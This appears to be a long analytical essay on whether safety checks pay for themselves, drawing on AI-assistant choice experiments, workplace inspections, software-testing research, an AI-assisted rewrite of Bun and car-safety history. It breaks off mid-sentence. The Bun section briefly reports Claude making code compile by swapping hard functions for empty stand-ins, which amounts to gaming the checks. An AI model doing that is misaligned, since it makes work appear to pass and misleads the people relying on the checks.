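Researchers often use choice experiments to measure what a safety feature is worth to buyers. They show people pairs of products with randomly varied features and prices, and ask which one they would choose. If adding a feature drives away as many people as an $11 price rise would, avoiding that feature is worth about $11 to them.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran an experiment with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans and could decline both. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to stop the company from training models on what they wrote. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

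This result is better for companies that sell privacy than for companies that sell oversight. One way to catch misuse is to have staff read suspicious conversations, but if customers would pay to avoid this, the gain in demand (D) from such monitoring is negative, even when it protects other people. Zou did not ask whether customers would mind less if reviewers read only conversations that a filter had flagged.

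The dollar figures are probably too high, because they leave out the cases where people chose neither plan and because nobody had to pay. In the same survey, over 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes the gap to ignorance, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and those who did know used more privacy tools. But people who care about privacy are also more likely to look up the policy, so the link between knowing the policy and using privacy tools may be another selection effect.

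Higher trust also did not mean higher market share. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Claude's share was much higher in coding, at 33%, which fits Kahn's account of businesses that choose Claude largely for its coding.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with small real-money stakes, in which 50 coins were worth a dollar. The 610 participants could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins or let an AI system personalise it, which raised its value to 35. The AI option carried a risk of a data leak that would cost them 30 coins later. Some participants knew that the risk was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same odds of the same loss, but from a lottery with no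 data leak.

When the odds were known, about half of each group chose the AI option, so the threat of a leak deterred people no more than the financial risk alone. When the odds were unclear, 56% of the lottery group chose it, compared with 42% of those whose preferences might be leaked and 34% of those who might have details such as age and income leaked. This supports the commercial case for giving customers proof of safety, because they may be avoiding uncertainty as much as danger.

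Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee a safe system in a second round. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them. That could not exceed 15 coins, because the AI option was worth only 15 more than the standard one. The average bid was 17.7 coins among those who had used the AI and 13.6 among those who had not.

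Erlei and colleagues reasonably conclude that people will pay for verified privacy. But participants bid about the same amount when the threat was only a lottery, so they were mainly paying to protect their own money. The label was also perfectly reliable, which no real certificate is, and only about 30 cents was at stake.

A certificate had much less effect in a study where its value was harder to see. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser as unbiased, and others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it would respect their preferences. Neither statement had much effect on trust compared with no information. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust more. A bank's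 purchasing department would study a certificate more closely than these participants did, but none of the experiments here tested such a buyer.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) comes closest to comparing how a safety problem and a model's ability affect people's choice of chatbot. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which can lead them into bad decisions. Participants used a chatbot without knowing which model it was, then said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The researchers acted on that choice for some of them. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o. If that difference reflects ability, ability affected their choice nearly four times as much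 as sycophancy did.

A company that warns users about its chatbot's sycophancy may lose a little goodwill without protecting them any better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, a label that disclosed a chatbot's sycophancy made participants slightly less willing to return to it but did not make its advice less influential. The drop in willingness was 0.15 standard deviations, which would put about 44% of the people who saw the label above the average of those who didn't.

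Price strongly influences demand throughout. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, reports an experiment with 1,989 Americans in which making a service free sharply raised interest, though privacy also shifted demand. Another choice experiment, listed in the AEA RCT Registry for May 2026, was designed to vary accuracy, price and privacy, which would show how much accuracy people will give up for privacy.

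These experiments lend some support to the claim that checking quality and giving outsiders proof can raise demand, but they all concern harm to the user. None tested whether people would pay more, or accept a weaker model, to make strangers safer from a cyberattack or a pathogen.

### Inspecting firms at random

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chooses some of the workplaces it inspects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this as a natural experiment, comparing 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen.

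Choosing at random which workplaces to inspect guards against selection effects, but with only a few hundred workplaces, one group could still end up with more sawmills and the other with more bakeries by chance. Matching each inspected workplace with a similar uninspected one makes that less likely. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's summary of the study, the researchers also compared how the two groups changed over time, as in the difference-in-differences method.

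Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance payments that injured employees receive. The average injury therefore cost about 19% less, perhaps because serious accidents fell most. The researchers found no clear effect on firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

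The comparison is directly relevant to the fear that a careful firm will lose to a careless one, because inspected firms had to compete with firms that had not been inspected. The study also covered single-plant firms, as Harvard's summary (2012) notes. This helps because the effect of one inspection would be too small to detect in the total sales of a company with 50 plants.

Finding no detectable job loss does not show that there was none. A study of this size can rule out a disaster for the typical inspected firm but could easily miss moderate harm. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of the 409 uninspected firms and 32 of the inspected ones had closed, inspections would appear to have raised closures by 60%, but a gap of that size could still be due to chance. Judging a null result means checking whether the largest loss within its margin of error would matter.

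The outcomes the researchers measured could also stay level while profits fell. If a firm with a 10% profit margin starts spending 2% of its sales on machine guards and training, it loses a fifth of its profit, but it may still sell as much and employ as many people.

This leaves open whether the inspections paid for themselves. If the savings from fewer injuries exceeded the cost of the improvements, firms had been missing a profitable investment before they were inspected. If not, the inspections cost firms money, but too little for the study to detect. In either case, the firms did not choose to be inspected, so the result is better evidence that a state can require more safety without ruining firms than that firms gain by choosing it.

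Workplace injuries also differ from many AI harms in who pays for them. Employers already pay for some of the harm to their workers through compensation insurance, so a safer workplace saves them money, but an AI company often pays nothing when its model helps someone hurt a stranger. Injuries are common enough to count, whereas in a study of 818 AI companies there might be no catastrophe in either group, however useful the inspections were.

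### What laboratory overheads leave out

The 0.8% computing overhead is only part of a filter's direct cost, and it excludes revenue lost when customers leave. Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few customers may be refused often. Suppose biology laboratories send one in every 1,000 requests and receive half of all refusals. A filter that refuses 0.05% of all traffic would then refuse 25% of their requests. This concern is realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Only a company's own accounts could show how much revenue it loses to such restrictions.

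Delaying a launch to test a safeguard can cost more than running the safeguard. If a company's new model would bring in $100m a month and cost $40m a month to run, a filter that adds 0.8% to the running cost would cost $0.32m a month. If testing the filter delays the launch by a month, the company forgoes up to $60m, enough to pay for the filter's computing for more than 15 years. The loss would be smaller if customers waited, and larger if they signed a contract with a rival. None of the experiments on safety training or filters measured the cost of delay.

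The computing overhead also leaves out staff time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's filter, which comes to about $260,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That excludes the work of the engineers who built the filter, and the paper lists 29 authors. Anthropic can spread such a cost over a vast number of conversations, but a startup would pay much the same for far fewer. An overhead expressed as a percentage of computing therefore understates the cost of safeguards most at small firms. Measuring the staff time requires timing people doing the same work with and without the checks, as software researchers have done with programmers who write their tests before their code.

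## Software testing: does checking make delivery faster?

Programmers have argued for half a century about whether checking their work slows them down, and some of them kept records. Software is a good place to look for the gain from speed (G) because a software team, like a team building AI agents, can usually change its product again the next day. AI governance vendors promise faster launches, as sellers of software testing did long before them.

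An automated test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the right answer. If a shop's checkout should charge $54 for a $50 basket with 8% tax, the test submits that basket and fails if the total is anything else. Writing the test might take ten minutes, but running it takes a fraction of a second, and the team can run it thousands of times. In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it is added to the product. Continuous integration builds on both practices. Whenever someone submits a change, a server adds it to the shared code, rebuilds the product and runs all the tests. A programmer who breaks the checkout in the morning finds out before lunch, while the change is still fresh in mind.

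### The claim that late faults cost 100 times more

The usual commercial argument for checking is that a fault gets more expensive to fix the longer it remains. A mistaken sentence in a specification takes a minute to correct on the day someone writes it, but a year later hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and a printed manual may depend on it. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites an estimate that mistakes in the requirements cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once they reach users.

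That estimate came from Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, and a colleague. Boehm had described the effect in 1976 and drew a famous curve of it in a 1981 textbook, using figures from large projects at TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations and found that nearly all of them led to that book or to Boehm's related papers. The data points from the original studies were never published.

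Boehm later qualified the claim. Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that fixing a fault after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, but that the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Good design also lowers the ratio in large systems by confining most repairs to one part of the code.

Other writers were less careful. In *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (Morendil, 2016), Laurent Bossavit, a programmer who posts as Morendil, traces a popular version of the cost figures to a 1982 textbook by Roger Pressman. The textbook put the relative cost of fixing a fault at 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 67 after release. Pressman's only source was the notes of an IBM training course. Later authors stopped citing Pressman and credited the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", as if it had done a study, and one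 conference paper dated the research to 2009. According to Bossavit's *Rubric*, the institute was an internal training programme that had given up that name by 1982.

Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* describes a chart by Robert Grady that many authors cite but redraw in a way that changes its meaning. Grady compared faults by when programmers introduced them, not when they found them. According to an earlier article, apparently about the same study, repair times were not accurately recorded.

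Bossavit criticizes Boehm's own curve almost as harshly. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes Bossavit as saying that the evidence falls short of any reasonable standard of research, and adds that one of the studies behind the curve found a 2 to 1 ratio in the opposite direction. A reader with 35 years in the industry disagreed, telling Bossavit that old internal reports, including IBM's, had shown increases of about the size Pressman gave, and Bossavit asked to see the reports.

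### What happened on 171 projects

Besides criticising the sources, Menzies and colleagues analysed records from 171 commercial projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, many of them for banks and makers of medical devices. The programmers had timed their work by the minute and recorded the stages at which each fault entered the product and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it removed, so their time per fault includes finding the fault as well as repairing it.

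| Where the fault began | First review | Integration test (with other people's code) | System test (the whole product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 minutes | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 minutes | 14 | 13 |

These figures are medians. In Boehm's ratios, a requirements fault costs 50 times as much to fix in testing as at the start. At that ratio, the right-hand end of the first row would be about 11 hours instead of 24 minutes. Most of the observed increases were too small or too uncertain to count as differences. The one clear exception was planning mistakes, which took three times as long to fix when programmers found them while testing individual pieces of code.

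This is strong evidence against a hundredfold rise during development, but weak evidence against a modest one. Repair times varied so much that the statistical tests could easily have missed a real doubling. Medians are also a poor guide to a firm's total repair costs. If 95 faults take 15 minutes each and five take six working days each, the median is 15 minutes, yet the five slow ones account for about 90% of the total time. Computer Things' *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), a newsletter issue by a teacher of software verification, mentions a study in which the faults that took six days or more were mostly ones that careful design could have caught, such as features that interfere with each other. The issue tentatively concludes that late faults do cost more, and finds the research in favour of code review and quick feedback much more convincing than any particular ratio.

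The records also stop at delivery, and Boehm found the highest costs after that point. All the teams used the same disciplined method, with reviews at each stage, and they removed 44% of their faults before writing any code. Two of the four researchers work for the institute that teaches the method. Perhaps late faults were easy to fix on these projects because early checks had already caught the serious ones, so the result may partly reflect the success of early checking. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and claim only that Boehm's steep curve does not hold everywhere.

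Most of the evidence fits the rule in *Another question* (Jones, 2018) that the cost of a repair depends on the setting. Where code is cheap to run, faults are usually cheap to fix, but a fault in thousands of machines already in the field can be very expensive. AI products differ in the same way. A company can replace a chatbot overnight if it runs it on its own servers, but it can't get back the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

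### How NIST arrived at $59.5 billion

In 2002 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, estimated that finding software defects late cost the United States $59.5 billion a year, or 0.6% of its economy (*The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing*).

The researchers, from the Research Triangle Institute, interviewed 10 developers of engineering software and surveyed 179 car and aerospace companies that used it. In finance, they interviewed four developers and surveyed 98 users. From the answers they estimated what faults cost, and compared this with what the cost would be if developers found every fault at the stage where they introduced it. They then worked out a cost per employee and applied it to the rest of manufacturing and services.

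That scenario is unachievable, so NIST also gives a lower figure of $22.2 billion for improvements that seemed feasible. This figure is based on developers' guesses about what better tools would save them and users' guesses about what they would save if their software had half as many faults.

Neither number deserves much weight as a measurement. Developers' share of the national total, $21.2 billion, is based on interviews with 14 developers. NIST's summary gives the cost to the two industries as $5.85 billion, but the tables in the full report add up to $5.18 billion. NIST also hoped the study would identify research it could offer to industry, so it had some reason to welcome a large figure. But the estimate leaves out disasters such as deaths, which would have raised it. A reader of Bossavit's notes suggests that the common claim of a fifteenfold cost in testing comes from a table in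 the same report. NIST labels that table "Example Only" in the report's list of tables.

NIST's finding about who pays is more useful. Users bore $38.3 billion of the $59.5 billion, through working around faults and cleaning up after them. If that is even roughly right, a developer who counts only its own costs sees little more than a third of the benefit of finding faults sooner. NIST thought developers invested too little in testing methods, partly because of pressure to reach the market before their competitors. This pressure is the cost of delay (W) in the firm's calculation, here in an industry where the product's own buyers suffer the faults.

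Boehm and Basili give a rough idea of when the extra work pays for itself. In their model, which draws on 161 projects, very dependable software costs about 50% more to write. But maintaining it costs 15% less than writing it, whereas maintaining undependable software costs 50% more than writing it. They assume that 30% of a typical product's life-cycle cost is development and 70% is maintenance. With the cost of writing undependable software set at 1, the comparison is:

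- Undependable: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35
- Dependable: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × (0.85 × 1.5) = 1.34

So over a program's long life, higher quality costs roughly nothing extra, before counting any harm from the faults themselves. For a program that the firm will discard after six months, the extra 50% is mostly a loss. A young company that doubts it will exist in two years has a sound reason to weigh testing differently than a bank does.

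### Writing the tests first

Some programmers go further and write each test before the code it checks, a practice called test-driven development. They watch the test fail, write just enough code to make it pass, and start again, often every few minutes. The best-known evidence for the practice is a 2008 study of three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM, by Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, rates it among the stronger studies on the subject.

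The researchers compared each team with a similar one that did not use test-driven development. Before release, the IBM team had 39% fewer faults per thousand lines of code, and the Microsoft teams had 62%, 76% and 91% fewer. Managers estimated that development took 15% to 35% longer. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) reports that the teams thought easier maintenance made up for the extra time. Maximilien and Williams report in *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM* that an earlier IBM project had about half the faults of a comparable system, with little effect on productivity.

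The teams were not randomly assigned to use the method. Aranda points out that the Microsoft teams chose it as a group and that no manager enforced it, so it is unclear whether it would have worked if managers had required it. Teams that volunteered may also have had better programmers, and this kind of selection effect makes governance tools look more effective than they are.

The figures also don't show whether the method saved time. Suppose a team would spend 1,000 hours on a product and leave 100 faults for its testers. Writing tests first adds 250 hours and prevents 60 of the faults. The team breaks even if each prevented fault would have taken a little over four hours to deal with. At the 13 minutes per coding fault that Menzies and colleagues found in system testing, the team would save only 13 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because about a quarter of the faults they studied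 were slips in comments and documents. But the gap is so wide that, for test-first development to save time overall, most of the savings would have to come after release, from preventing faults that customers would otherwise have found.

Controlled experiments show smaller benefits. In 2003 Boby George and Laurie Williams had 24 professional programmers, working in pairs, write the same small program. The pairs assigned to write tests first passed 18% more of the researchers' checks than the other pairs and took 16% longer. Many of the other pairs did not write the tests they were supposed to write at the end, so the experiment partly compared testing with not testing. Hakan Erdogmus and colleagues (2005) found that students who wrote tests first wrote more tests, but the average quality of their programs was no higher.

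Yahya Rafique and Vojislav Mišić (2013) pooled 27 studies of test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before code. They found a small improvement in quality and little overall effect on productivity, though in industrial studies quality improved more and productivity fell more. Davide Fucci and colleagues (2017) observed 39 professionals and found that working in short, even steps was associated with better results, while the order of test and code made little difference. This may explain the mixed results, since quick feedback may help more than writing tests first.

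### Approval boards and the DORA surveys

The largest body of evidence on speed comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that has surveyed people who build and run software since 2014 and has belonged to Google since 2018. Its researchers ask respondents how often their team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers. They also ask how the team works, and look for practices associated with good results on these measures.

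*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who ran the programme, drew on over 23,000 survey responses and reported that fast teams broke things less often. In the 2017 survey, the best teams released 46 times as often as the worst, and their changes failed about a fifth as often. A plausible explanation is that small releases make faults easier to find. If something breaks after a quarterly release of 200 changes, any of them could be at fault, while a team that released three changes this morning has only three to check. Nobody can release every morning without automated tests, so on this account the tests make both the speed and the reliability possible.

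*Accelerate* also compares ways of approving changes, which is the closest this literature comes to a test of AI governance committees. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released less often, took longer over each change and recovered more slowly from failures, yet their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on review by colleagues or had no approval process did better. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that outside approval is worse than having no approval process.

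That goes further than the data allow. Organisations put approval boards over systems they are afraid of breaking. A board might halve the failure rate of changes to a bank's fragile old payment system, from 20% to 10%. If changes to a sturdier system elsewhere fail 10% of the time without a board, a survey would find no difference between the two, and the board would look useless. The evidence that boards cause delay is easier to believe, because waiting for a meeting takes time whatever the system is like.

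Sampling is the other weakness. DORA's researchers sent the early surveys out through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass them on, so nobody knows who didn't answer. They targeted people who already knew about DevOps, the movement that favours frequent automated releases, and those people may be inclined to report that it works. Each respondent also describes the team's methods and rates its results, as in the AI governance surveys. The pattern also doesn't hold every year. In 2024, 20% of changes failed in the second-fastest group of teams, compared with 10% in the slower group below it.

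Since then, DORA has studied what happens when AI writes much of the code. In its 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people found that teams using more AI now delivered more software, but their releases were still less stable. DORA describes AI as an amplifier that helps well-organised teams and exposes problems in disorganised ones. These findings are correlations, but they are what one would expect if AI speeds up coding while teams' checks stay the same.

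### Moving half a million lines in 11 days

A project from May 2026 shows how quickly software can be rewritten when the checks are already in place. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Anthropic's model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days.

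Bun kept having memory errors, which the team found through tests, random trials and crashes. Jarred Sumner chose Rust because its compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run, rejects many such errors before the code runs. His reason fits Boehm's argument for catching errors early.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece, one copy wrote the Rust code and at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. At one point Claude made code compile by replacing the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject workarounds that needed a long excuse, and the problem stopped.

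None of this showed that the new program did what the old one had done, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests for that. The team had written them in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on either version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. When the project's servers first ran the tests, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner accepted the new code only after every test had passed on six kinds of computer, and he reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

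Those servers tested the code 135 times in about a week. A board that reviewed the code once a week would need more than two and a half years to check it that many times.

Sumner estimates that the computing cost $165,000 and that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand. The $165,000 leaves out the cost of the tests, which the team had built up over years for other reasons. Sumner also says the team would never have attempted the move without AI, so it is wrong to say that testing cut a year of work to 11 days. The tests let the team trust a million new lines of code that no person could have read properly in that time.

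By July the team knew of 19 regressions that the checks had missed, where something that worked before the move had broken, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One instruction ran in the debugging version but was left out of the version users receive, so a feature failed only for users. In another case, a placeholder that Claude had left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. But the new version also fixed 128 existing bugs. The team kept checking after the merge, with 11 rounds of security review and a system that feeds Bun large amounts of unusual input, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

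Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so the account is also good publicity for Claude. Part of it is easy to check. Willison (2026), another programmer, looked inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found signs of the new Bun before its official release. There is no version of Bun built without tests for comparison. Still, the account shows step by step how checking led to speed, which the surveys do not.

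### Which kinds of AI oversight resemble a test suite

Bun's tests were worthwhile because they gave results quickly, took few resources to rerun, and caught faults that would otherwise have affected Bun's own team and users. The tests could also use the old version's behavior as the right answer. The degree to which AI oversight has these advantages varies widely.

| Oversight | How soon it gives an answer | Cost of repeating it | Who suffers if it misses something |
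|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning old customer conversations after each change to an agent | Minutes | Low | Mostly the firm and its customers |
| An automatic limit on refunds | At once | Almost nothing | The firm |
| A committee that approves every agent | Days or weeks | The same each time | Depends on the agent |
| An outside audit | Weeks or months | High | The firm and the buyers who relied on it |
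| A filter against help with pathogens | At once | Low | Strangers |
| Holding back a model | No answer, only time to look for one | The full cost of delay | Mostly strangers |

Quality checks are the kind of AI oversight most like software testing. A retailer that has saved 300 old conversations can test a cheaper model on them and know the same day whether it still quotes the right prices. Without them, staff would have to test the model by hand or let customers discover its mistakes. The vendors' claim about speed is believable for these checks, and Dataiku gives roughly the right reason: a team can reuse much of what it built for its first agent when it adds a second.

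Software testing is an imperfect comparison for AI oversight, because an AI model can answer the same question differently each time. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test conversations without one. Testers need many more cases than they would for a checkout, and they often need a person or another model to judge whether an answer is acceptable. Also, nobody was trying to get around Bun's test suite, but people who want to misuse a model will keep searching for cases that nobody tested.

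Like an automated test, a pathogen filter is fast and cheap to run, and engineers can keep making it cheaper, as Anthropic's engineers did. But its faults mostly hurt strangers, so the company gets little return on the protection even when automation lowers its cost.

The evidence on approval boards suggests that a firm should not send every small change to a committee, but it is a poor guide to whether a frontier AI company should have one for its largest decisions. The teams DORA surveyed were mostly shipping changes they could reverse within hours or days, and DORA counted failures as events a team recovers from. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, cannot take them back, so a few weeks of slow, expensive argument beforehand may be worthwhile.

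## Car safety: when it sold and when it needed law

Software tests can pay for themselves by saving the maker time, but seat belts save carmakers no time. Without pressure from laws or lawsuits, they pay for themselves only if buyers want them. The history of car safety is therefore a fairly direct test of the gain in demand (D). The test also favors finding a gain, because a belt mainly protects the car's buyers and their passengers.

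### Ford's 1956 campaign

Researchers at Cornell University found that being thrown from a car in a crash more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, although many American motorists in the early 1950s believed it would save their lives. Ford then compared 81 cars that had seat belts with 81 similar cars that didn't, in similar accidents, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history commissioned by the US Department of Transportation, describes how Ford tried to market these findings.

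Every 1956 Ford came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash and a mirror less likely to shatter. Belts and padding were extras, which Ford supplied at cost. Padding cost $16, or $25 with belts. *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, The Henry Ford museum's note on the sales catalogue, describes a $9 belt option, which matches the difference. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

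In November 1956 Ford compared the first-year sales of its safety options with those of earlier novelties:

| Option | First year | Share of buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | about 14% (one in seven) |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The comparison favors the belts, since an automatic transmission cost far more than $9. The figure for belts is also uncertain. Ronan gives 11.2% elsewhere in the same history, and Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline*, an article on a website for car enthusiasts, gives 20%. In both accounts, demand exceeded supply. Robert McNamara, who ran the campaign, told Congress that manufacturers used to supplying about 50 buckles a month had to supply 1,000 a day.

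So a substantial minority of buyers would pay a little for safety, but it is much less clear that safety sold cars. Chevrolet pulled ahead that winter, and in January Ford's managers ordered a return to advertising style and performance. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records that many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell."

The sales records don't support such a firm conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, although Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own. Some Ford executives thought the campaign had sold an extra 200,000 cars. Ronan concludes that safety did sell. But Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after the safety advertisements had stopped. The 1956 rise of less than one percentage point is too small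 to settle the question.

Executives at General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, reportedly complained to Ford that talk of collisions took the fun out of driving and would hurt sales of every make. If they were right, a safety campaign lowers rivals' sales as well as the advertiser's, which gives rivals a reason to want it stopped. An AI company that warns the public about AI may face similar complaints. But Ford's campaign also led competitors to follow. GM had planned not to offer seat belts, but by late 1955 it was selling them as an option.

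Buyers had little way to tell a good seat belt from a bad one. When the product-testing organisation Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two thirds failed its minimum standards, including some that carmakers offered as options.

### Belts that people bought but didn't wear

In 1959 Volvo introduced a better design, the three-point belt, which joins a lap strap and a shoulder strap at a single buckle. The company patented the belt but let other carmakers use it without charge. This gave up a possible competitive advantage but greatly increased the benefit to the public, because far more people drive other makes than drive Volvos. Volvo seems to have kept its reputation for safety even without exclusive use of the belt. *Advanced Air Bags* (1998), from the Mercatus Center, a university centre sceptical of regulation, cited Volvo's advertising as evidence that carmakers profit from promoting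 safety.

Many people had seat belts in their cars but did not wear them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) noted that even after belts became standard equipment, fewer than 20% of people in cars wore them. A company can likewise buy AI monitoring software and ignore its alerts.

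The law came after a decade of voluntary effort. Ralph Nader attacked the industry in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the following year. The act led to federal safety standards, one of which required a belt for every forward-facing seat in new cars from January 1968. Getting people to wear the belts was harder. In the 1970s the government tried a device that stopped the engine from starting until people buckled up. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* calls the attempt futile and argues that it made the public less enthusiastic about safety.

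### The first airbags for sale

Regulators liked airbags because they need no cooperation from the driver. John Hetrick, an engineering technician, patented an early version in 1953, but making airbags reliable took decades. The bag had to inflate within about 40 milliseconds of a crash, and never at any other time. By late 1969 Ford planned to sell cars with airbags, but its chief body engineer reported that the bags had struck child-sized dummies hard enough to kill a child. That year the government told the industry to expect a rule, with a target date of January 1972.

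GM went further than its rivals, offering airbags on large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs for the 1974 to 1976 model years at $181 to $300. It could build 100,000 such cars a year but made 10,321 in all. The *Wall Street Journal* accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales. Invention & Technology finds that hard to believe of a company that had spent so much on the engineering, though dealers can easily have different interests from the head office. Liability usually encourages caution, but the risk of lawsuits helped drive Eaton, a supplier that had worked on airbags since 1964, out of the business in 1978. Eaton also cited the small market.

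The political fight over the rule lasted 15 years. In 1984 the government settled on a phased requirement for "passive restraints", which meant either airbags or belts that wrapped around the occupant automatically. Every new car had to have one or the other by the 1990 model year. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars and light trucks by the 1998 model year.

### What made buyers change their minds

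Demand for airbags rose between those two laws. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) cites surveys in which the share of consumers willing to pay an extra $500 for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) attributes the increase to stories of real crashes that spread through the media and among friends.

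In one such story, two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop in Virginia in March 1990 at a combined speed of 70 miles an hour. Both cars had airbags, and both drivers had only minor injuries, although one wasn't wearing a seat belt. The drivers later appeared together in a public safety film.

Mannering and Winston conclude that the market worked efficiently and that their findings cast doubt on the value of regulation. The Mercatus Center agrees, and quotes an acknowledgement in a government report that the trend towards airbags was under way before the 1991 law.

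But the earlier rule had already changed buyers' options. From 1990 a new car had to have either airbags or automatic belts, and most people found automatic belts awkward. A buyer who preferred an airbag to an automatic belt might not have paid a few hundred dollars for one if the alternative was a car with neither. Rohlfs and colleagues report that Chrysler's 1988 decision to put airbags in all its cars did much to spread them, and that Chrysler said it was mainly responding to regulation. Ford and GM moved more slowly and said that customers wouldn't pay. Buyers did want airbags by the early 1990s, but this demand grew alongside a legal requirement, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without one.

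### The price of an airbag

Economists often estimate what a feature is worth to buyers by comparing the prices of products with and without it. *The Price of Safety* (Boulding and Purohit, 1996) did this for cars and found that buyers valued airbags and anti-lock brakes roughly as much as an economist would predict from the deaths they prevent. But luxury cars got airbags first, so part of the price difference attributed to airbags may be for leather seats or a bigger engine.

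Rohlfs and colleagues reduced this problem by looking at used cars. Each model gained airbags in a particular year, so buyers could choose between cars of the same model made just before and just after the change. In 1991, when airbags were rare, a driver's airbag added an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 to the price of a used car, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by $300 to $1,100 a year.

The premium can fall without people losing interest. When few cars have a feature, the buyers who want it most compete for those cars and set the price. As the supply grows, sellers have to attract less eager buyers, which lowers the premium. The 1991 figure therefore reflects a keen minority, while the later ones reflect the public more broadly. By the early 2000s the premium had fallen below zero, perhaps because some buyers had come to think airbags were dangerous.

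The same research allows a rough check on whether buyers were being sensible. A driver's airbag prevented about 20 deaths a year for every million cars. In the published version of the study, Rohlfs and colleagues (2015) estimated that the median buyer's choices implied a value of $9 million to $11 million for each death prevented. At $10 million, the airbag was worth

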